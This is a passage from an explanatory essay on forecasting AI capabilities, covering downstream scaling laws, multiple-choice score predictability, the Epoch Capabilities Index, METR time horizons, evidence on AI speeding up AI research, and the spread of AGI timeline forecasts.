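The dispute also depends on what counts as having an ability. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that a metric must correspond to actual mastery of the task as well as have a suitable mathematical form. Someone who needs a correct sum gets little from nine correct digits out of ten, so for that person the jump is real. A smooth measure still helps a forecaster if it makes the jump predictable. It does in the ten-token example, because anyone who knows how fast the loss on the answers is falling can calculate when the score will rise.

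### Why multiple-choice scores are harder to predict

That calculation doesn't work for a multiple-choice test, because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4. If it divides the other 0.6 equally among three wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the model chooses correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it chooses that option. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases.

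Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how scoring affects predictability, using five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between models' training compute and their results, first using the log probability of the right answer and then using each later stage of the scoring. On ARC Challenge, a science test, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. The share fell to 40% after the researchers rescaled the probabilities of the listed options to add up to one, and it fell further after they converted those probabilities into right or wrong answers. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

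The Brier score did not restore the correlation, because it also depends on the probabilities assigned to the wrong options. This qualifies the 2023 argument, since replacing accuracy with a continuous measure may make a curve look smoother without making it easier to predict.

Schaeffer and Schoelkopf's team explains why the effects of the wrong options don't average out, even over a large test. Moving probability from one wrong option to another doesn't affect accuracy unless one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. Larger models also tend to give more probability to both the right and wrong options, by amounts that vary enormously between questions. The team suggests fitting a separate trend to every wrong option of every question, but doesn't know whether such trends would extrapolate.

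### Predicting scores in two steps or one

Developers want to know what a large model will be able to do before they pay to train it. To estimate this, many fit one curve that predicts loss from compute, as in an ordinary scaling law, and a second that predicts task score from loss. The second curve is often S-shaped, starting at the score a model would get by guessing and leveling off at a maximum.

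The versions use different losses. *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the pretraining loss and fits the second curve only to models that already do better than chance. For its Llama 3 models, Meta used the loss on the correct answers to the test. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also uses the loss on the correct answers, and fits both curves to a "ladder" of small models.

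This method's weakness is that errors accumulate. Suppose a score rises by 50 points while the loss falls by 0.25 nats. If the first curve overestimates the loss by 0.02 nats, the predicted score will be 4 points too low, even if the second curve is perfect.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, proposed going straight from compute to score. At Apple they carried out 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens, and tested them on twelve benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Their formula is:

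−ln(Q) = A/C^α

Q is the score, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, Q is the score after correcting for guessing. With four options, for example, a raw score of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 20%.

The formula produces an S-shaped curve. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln(Q), the score could rise from 0.03% to 1.8%, 14%, 37%, 61% and 78%. The ten-token example has the same form, because −ln(Q) there is ten times the loss per token, so if that loss falls as a power law, −ln(Q) does too. Krajewski and colleagues chose the formula because it fitted. They don't claim that this reasoning explains the fit, and a benchmark score averages many questions of different difficulty.

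They fitted this formula and the two-step method to the same training runs, which used up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

| Method | Average relative error on the larger models |
|---|---|
| One step, with the formula above | 2.0% |
| One step, with a more flexible curve | 2.7% |
| Two steps, with an S-shaped second curve | 6.4% |
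| Two steps, with a straight second line | 6.7% |

A relative error of 2% means predicting about 61% when the true score is 60%. When the paper reports each benchmark separately, the one-step formula's average error is higher, at 4.7%, and its worst errors are on a coding test (13%) and school mathematics problems (10%). On ARC Challenge, the two-step method with the S-shaped curve fitted the smaller models better than the flexible one-step curve did but predicted the larger models worse, so a close fit did not guarantee a good extrapolation, as with Kaplan's scaling laws.

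Few predictions cover a longer range. Besides predicting GPT-4's loss, OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often it would solve problems from the coding test HumanEval. OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the success rate, much as Krajewski's team later did. The average followed the curve, although success on individual problems sometimes fell as models grew.

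### How many tasks follow a curve?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used in 2024 to argue that scores follow loss predictably. After a standard transformation of the loss, the scores lay close to a straight line on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the other 28, the scores were too noisy to predict, showed no trend, got worse with scale, changed direction or jumped.

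The trend also depended on which text the researchers used to measure loss. They compared models trained on two large collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of choosing the best continuation of a passage. Both groups of models followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. With loss measured on computer code instead, the models trained on C4 seemed to do much better at the same loss. On a test of answering questions in conversation, measuring loss on code instead of C4 reversed which training text looked better.

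Small changes to the experiment could matter as much. Lourie's team could compare Gadre's results with another project's on ten of the tasks. On a test of common sense, scores changed direction as loss fell in Gadre's version, which had fewer answer choices, but followed a clean curve in the other project's. On a test of yes-or-no questions, Gadre's models showed a trend, but the other project's models covered too narrow a range of losses to show one.

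The last case shows that some of the 61% may come from the experiments rather than the abilities. The 39% also includes only tasks whose scores fit a straight line, so it excludes tasks where scores improved a lot but along an S-shaped curve or after a jump. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may make these predictions reliable, as they did for training neural networks.

Krajewski's team worked in more favorable conditions, which probably explains most of the difference. All the models in their main experiment used the same recipe and the same mixture of text, and they fitted the curves without any model that scored less than 5 points above chance. They chose well-known benchmarks on which models of that size can make progress. They also warn that their predictions become reliable only above an amount of compute that varies by task.

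The mix of questions in a test may explain why scores rise suddenly on some tasks and gradually on others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a model whose skill rises steadily with the logarithm of its scale, while the test records only whether that skill exceeds a threshold. The score jumps if all the questions have about the same threshold and climbs gradually if the thresholds are spread out. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, also attribute poor predictions to uneven difficulty and propose grouping material by difficulty before making predictions.

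Hu and colleagues tested the second step of the two-step method separately. They used S-shaped curves to predict scores on 66 tasks from each model's true loss, so the first step added no error. The predictions were still off by an average of 3.56 percentage points. A neural network given the losses on individual tokens, along with the scores from the first fifth of each training run, was off by an average of 1.99 points. Versions given no losses or only average losses did worse, which suggests that averaging the loss discards useful information.

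When the S-shaped curves were applied to model families that differed in training text, size or design from those used to fit them, the error was about four times as large as for new runs of familiar models. The evidence therefore supports predicting the score on a known task for a somewhat larger model of the same family, once smaller models have started to do better than chance.

### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

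Two models with the same loss may have the same abilities, even if nobody can predict those abilities. This claim is weaker than predictability but might still be useful to a forecaster. In their 2026 paper on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues call this relationship the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss). They credit the finding to Mayilvahanan and others, who reported in 2025 that it holds across model sizes, training settings, network designs and even tokenizers, provided that the pretraining text stays the same. Lourie's team assumes that this result holds.

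If models with the same loss on the same text have the same abilities, a developer who finds a way to reach that loss with less compute also gets those abilities. That supports treating better training methods as extra effective compute. The claim doesn't help predict abilities at a loss that no model has reached, because there is no earlier model to compare with.

The condition about the text is also strict. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models on web pages, code, mathematics and other text from the same sources, changing only the proportions. With equal compute, the two series got different scores on tests of reasoning and common sense. They then compared published models from several companies and found that models with the same average loss on the test material could still score differently on MMLU and on a set of hard reasoning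 tasks. They measured loss per character, so differences between the models' tokenizers don't explain the result.

Krajewski's team found a more extreme case. When they trained models only on C4, scores on general tests still followed their formula, but scores in mathematics and coding stayed at chance even at the largest compute, 6 × 10^21 FLOP, because C4 contained too little of either subject.

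Ge and colleagues tried to make loss a better predictor of task scores by giving some tokens more weight than others in the average. A token that completes a step of reasoning may reveal more about a model's ability to reason than a common word does. They used the scores of existing models to set the weights, and could then predict the scores of other models, typically to within about 3 points. This is good evidence that the losses on individual tokens contain information about ability that the plain average hides. But setting the weights requires test scores, so a forecaster can't use the method for an ability that has no test.

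Developers often change their mix of training text from one generation of models to the next. Anyone who extends today's relation between loss and scores ten years ahead is assuming that those changes will have little effect or will only improve the scores.

### Scores after further training

Most of these studies test models that have only been pretrained. Zhang and colleagues fitted curves to the best scores after later training, and these are also S-shaped. For a model pretrained with 10^24 FLOP, they estimate that developers can reach 83% on a test of following instructions, 56% on a harder version of MMLU and 54% on the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics.

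The researchers fitted each curve to the models of one period and checked it against those released in the next. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%, so those curves stayed valid for a few months. In mathematics, newer models exceeded the earliest curve more often than the intended 2%, so pretraining compute alone could not have predicted their scores. The checks covered only the range of compute common to both periods, so they don't show that the curves can predict the scores of much larger models.

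Zhang and colleagues also found that models' best scores after further training rose much more consistently with pretraining compute than their scores right after pretraining. Among models that had only been pretrained, larger ones quite often scored lower than smaller ones. Tests of such models may therefore make the effect of scale look more erratic than it is for the models people use.

### Tasks without scores

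All of these methods need existing models' scores on the task, and usually scores above chance. Hu's neural network comes closest to an exception, since it made good predictions for 13 tasks withheld from its training. But it still needed each model's scores on those tasks from the first fifth of that model's training run.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues counted dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. They called these tasks prime candidates for future emergence, but could not predict which ones larger models would learn, or when. The scores were compatible both with success after another tenfold increase in compute and with no success at all.

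Forecasts of transformative AI depend heavily on tasks like these, and they also involve far more compute than the experiments cover. The Direct Approach's worked example gave a threshold of 10^31 FLOP, over 200 million times the compute of the largest run in Krajewski's experiments. Those experiments tested extrapolation by a factor of 6.7. A forecaster could extend one of the fitted curves to the threshold for a mathematics test, but would have little reason to trust the result, and would have no curve to extend for work that nobody has turned into a test.

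## Does ability at tasks add up to general capability?

A forecaster who could predict every test score would still have to show that a system with high scores could do most human work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) noted that leading models predicted text far better than people do but couldn't carry out substantial projects on their own. It proposed measuring models by the length of the tasks they can finish. Other forecasters use an index that combines many tests. Both measures are closer to useful work than loss is.

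Loss is still useful. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his weekly AI newsletter (*AI #197*) that OpenAI has published its base models' perplexity over time and suggested it as a measure of progress. Base-model perplexity, like any measure of pretraining, leaves out what later training adds.

### Two substitutes for loss

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score based on its results on dozens of benchmarks. Epoch AI borrowed the method from educational testing, where it makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. In its usual form, the method assumes:

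expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise with capability. If a benchmark's difficulty is 150 and a = 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73%, and one at 170 should score 88%. A model that has taken both an easy benchmark and a hard one links the two, so Epoch AI can put GPT-4 on the same scale as models for which GPT-4's tests are too easy.

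The highest score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 in late 2026, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data. That is about 14 points a year. Epoch AI finds the same rate for the period since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, but only 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

Small differences in the index mean little. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's o1-mini runs from 133 to 138, a range equal to about four months of progress. Epoch AI also re-estimates the whole scale as it adds results, so scores from different editions aren't comparable. A larger problem for forecasting is that no score corresponds to the ability to do a job. Epoch AI calls an ECI value "an abstract number" and converts it back into expected benchmark scores to interpret it.

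METR's time horizon has a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR's researchers measure it. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The researchers pay skilled professionals to do most of them and average the times of those who succeed. An AI agent attempts each task six times. The researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate against human time, and the 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

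An agent with a two-hour horizon may have better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR needs tasks that the model fails in order to locate the 50% point, and it has run short of them. It estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A revision of the test suite (METR, 2026) raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only five of those had measured human times. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that readings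 above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR has since added harder tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones, in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to the full title, these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure".

### How long a horizon is long enough?

Like loss, time horizons follow a trend with no built-in threshold, so someone still has to decide how long a horizon is enough, and for what. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* projected in October 2025 that, at the recent rate, AI would be able to do a month of software work by the end of 2027.

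The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, explicitly chose a required horizon when it forecast the arrival of an automated coder, an AI that could take over all the programming at a leading AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues first required a horizon of three years of human work, then reduced it to one year.

The table shows how much this matters if the trend continues. It starts from a horizon of 4 hours at 80% success in early 2026, which is the figure Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives for Claude Mythos Preview. METR's long-run doubling time is 7 months, and the more recent one is about 4 months.

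| Required horizon | Working hours | Date if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 167 | Early 2028 | Spring 2029 |
| One year | 2,000 | Early 2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Three years | 6,000 | Autumn 2029 | Spring 2032 |

The AI Futures Project's model gives earlier dates because it includes AI speeding up AI research. Cutting the required time horizon from three years to one moves the date by only six months at the faster rate. No company has yet replaced its programmers with AI, so no observation favors one year over three. For a different milestone, the start of serious self-improvement by AI, the same team guessed a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander warns that this guess might correspond to a very different number on METR's graph.

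METR cautions that an 8-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do any 8-hour job. Its task times are for people new to the problem, such as freelancers, and an employee who knows the project would be faster. Its tasks also have clear goals that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

### The case from broad improvement

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known argument that continued scaling will lead to general capability. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he compared GPT-2, released in 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He estimated that effective compute had grown by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between the two. Developers had also made models more useful through what he called "unhobbling", such as training them to hold conversations. He expected roughly five more orders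 of magnitude of effective compute by the end of 2027, along with more unhobbling. If these gains produced another jump of the same size, he thought it strikingly plausible that models could then do an AI researcher's work.

This argument depends on the breadth of the earlier gains, not on predicting any particular score. The same models got better at translation, coding, law exams and much else at once. The Capabilities Index offers some support, since one number per model could not summarize performance on dozens of benchmarks well if the best models at coding were usually poor at science.

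The weak point is that Aschenbrenner measured the jump in school years. This analogy was already loose when he extended it to future models, because a high-school student has abilities that GPT-4 lacked, such as learning a job over several months.

On METR's measure, though, the second jump came early. The time horizon rose from about 2 seconds for GPT-2 to about 4 minutes for GPT-4, a 120-fold increase over four years. It then rose another 240-fold in about three years, to 16 hours, the point at which METR's measurements become unreliable. Part of the increase came from reinforcement learning rather than more pretraining, but Aschenbrenner had counted such improvements as unhobbling.

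Scores on hard benchmarks have risen just as quickly. Leading models scored below 10% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, when it came out in early 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 74.2%, although that model could use tools and the early ones could not. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, and people judge whether a client would accept the work. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the score of any other model in its table. Fable 5.2 still failed on most of the projects, and the figure comes from the company that sells it, but it is better evidence of general capability than an exam score because clients had paid people to do these projects.

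In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, in a form that a computer can check. If the proof stands, it greatly extends what AI can do in a field where answers can be checked. Like Moravec's evidence from chess, it is much weaker evidence about AI's ability at work that has no such check.

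### Why high scores may not mean useful work

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton, argued the opposing case in *AI Scaling Myths* (2024). They wrote that scaling laws describe only the fall in perplexity, which hardly matters to users, who care about what new things a model can do. They added that no law predicts which abilities will appear at the next scale. They also expected a shortage of data and demand for cheaper models to limit further growth.

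Lowering pretraining loss stopped being the main way to improve models, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected, but models kept gaining new abilities in other ways. Their distinction between a measured quantity and a useful ability now applies to test scores as well as loss.

Language models have long done better on tests than at general work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018 they beat people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. Tests have since become much harder, but a gap remains. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its Capabilities Index.

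Some critics fault the design of the tests. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and that its tasks are artificial. For example, few of them penalize a single mistake, and none involves working with or against anyone else. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real ones, and has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

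OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report, is the most detailed published record of how agents do on real work. Agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures for three tasks with the broader categories reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

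| Work at OpenAI | Estimated success of agents |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

Naam uses these data to argue that the forecasts are badly wrong. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates derived from the Capabilities Index and METR's chart are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

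Part of the 33-fold gap was predictable, because METR's human times come from people unfamiliar with the project, and Naam notes that an insider might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four for everything else that makes real work harder. At a doubling time of four months, even the full gap would delay a forecast by only 20 months.

Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But at lower success rates, the length of task agents could handle more than doubled in seven months. In October they succeeded on 35% of tasks that took four to eight hours, compared with 23% of tasks half as long in March. The comparison is rough, because researchers may have given agents different work by October, but it suggests that agents' ability to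 sometimes complete long tasks is improving faster than their reliability on short ones.

Dependability matters because jobs consist of many connected tasks. If a project needs ten steps and an agent has an 80% chance of completing each, it completes all ten only 11% of the time. When failures are obvious, the agent can try again, and even at a 46% success rate it needs only about two attempts per step on average. Unnoticed failures are a bigger problem. TechRadar reports that work the agents present as finished can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction. Someone then has to check everything, which can use up much of the time saved.

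Mistakes are hardest to notice in work that depends on judgment, and METR included some work of this kind in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at judgment-based work too. METR rated the test designs of newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as borderline acceptable, and those of models from a year earlier as clearly below standard.

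Most tests also don't measure learning on the job. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models play a complicated board game repeatedly. The July 2026 results suggested that models struggle to learn from experience. An employee who never learned from earlier attempts would be of limited use, however well they did on the first day.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

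AI research is a useful test of whether ability at tasks adds up to general capability, because it combines coding with planning and judgment. Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems), the company said in August 2026 that it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold. This was good evidence for the sceptics, because the company saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its research even though its models did so well on coding tests.

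A METR report published on 5 November weakened it. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data, including results for three unreleased models. Since October 2025, the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Cotra, who now works at METR, read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

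The doubling is in scores on well-specified tests, so it can't show that those scores measure general capability. The claim about its cause is more useful, because if AI caused most of the speedup in a real research program, then its abilities did add up to something valuable outside a test. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for that claim, saying it could help competitors. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

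Another reason for caution is that, according to the report, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, yet progress only doubled. They may have overestimated, since METR relied on informal polls and interviews. They may also have done their own tasks 12 times as fast but then had to wait for experiments to finish.

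### What the spread of dates reflects

Forecasters with access to the same charts still disagree by decades. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that, after METR's report, Kokotajlo said an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, seemed likely in 2027. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from earlier in the year, took the horizon trend to suggest a median of three years to artificial general intelligence (AGI), although it expected the trend to slow. Alexander says the current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a median of 2050.

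These dates are for different events. Kokotajlo's date is for a development that would begin inside AI companies, where the work is mostly done on computers and AI is already good at coding. The expert panel's date is for AGI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Someone could consistently expect the first in 2027 and the second years later, if some occupations are hard to automate.

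The panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the panel gave an 80% chance. Its overall probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, and its unconditional median is later than 2050. This condition makes the panel's forecast look closer to Kokotajlo's than it is. However, the panel answered about six months before METR's report, and some of its members may since have moved to earlier dates, which would narrow the gap.

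*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, asked some AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when they would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecasts gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks but only by 2116 for occupations. The survey took place in 2023, so the dates are old, but the 69-year difference is still striking because an occupation consists of tasks. Some of the difference probably comes from the wording and order of the questions, but it also suggests that many researchers don't believe that ability at tasks simply adds up to the ability to do a job.

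More recently, Naam and Cotra both wrote about the evidence of November 2026. Cotra said that some of it "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Naam thinks data from real work in the same period show abilities far below what the benchmarks suggest. Neither disputes that scores are rising quickly, so they disagree mostly about how much general capability those scores indicate.

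The 80% horizon on OpenAI's own tasks was 16 minutes in October 2026. It would reach an eight-hour day in mid-2028 if it doubled every four months, or in late 2031 if it doubled once a year. Further data from companies could narrow this range.
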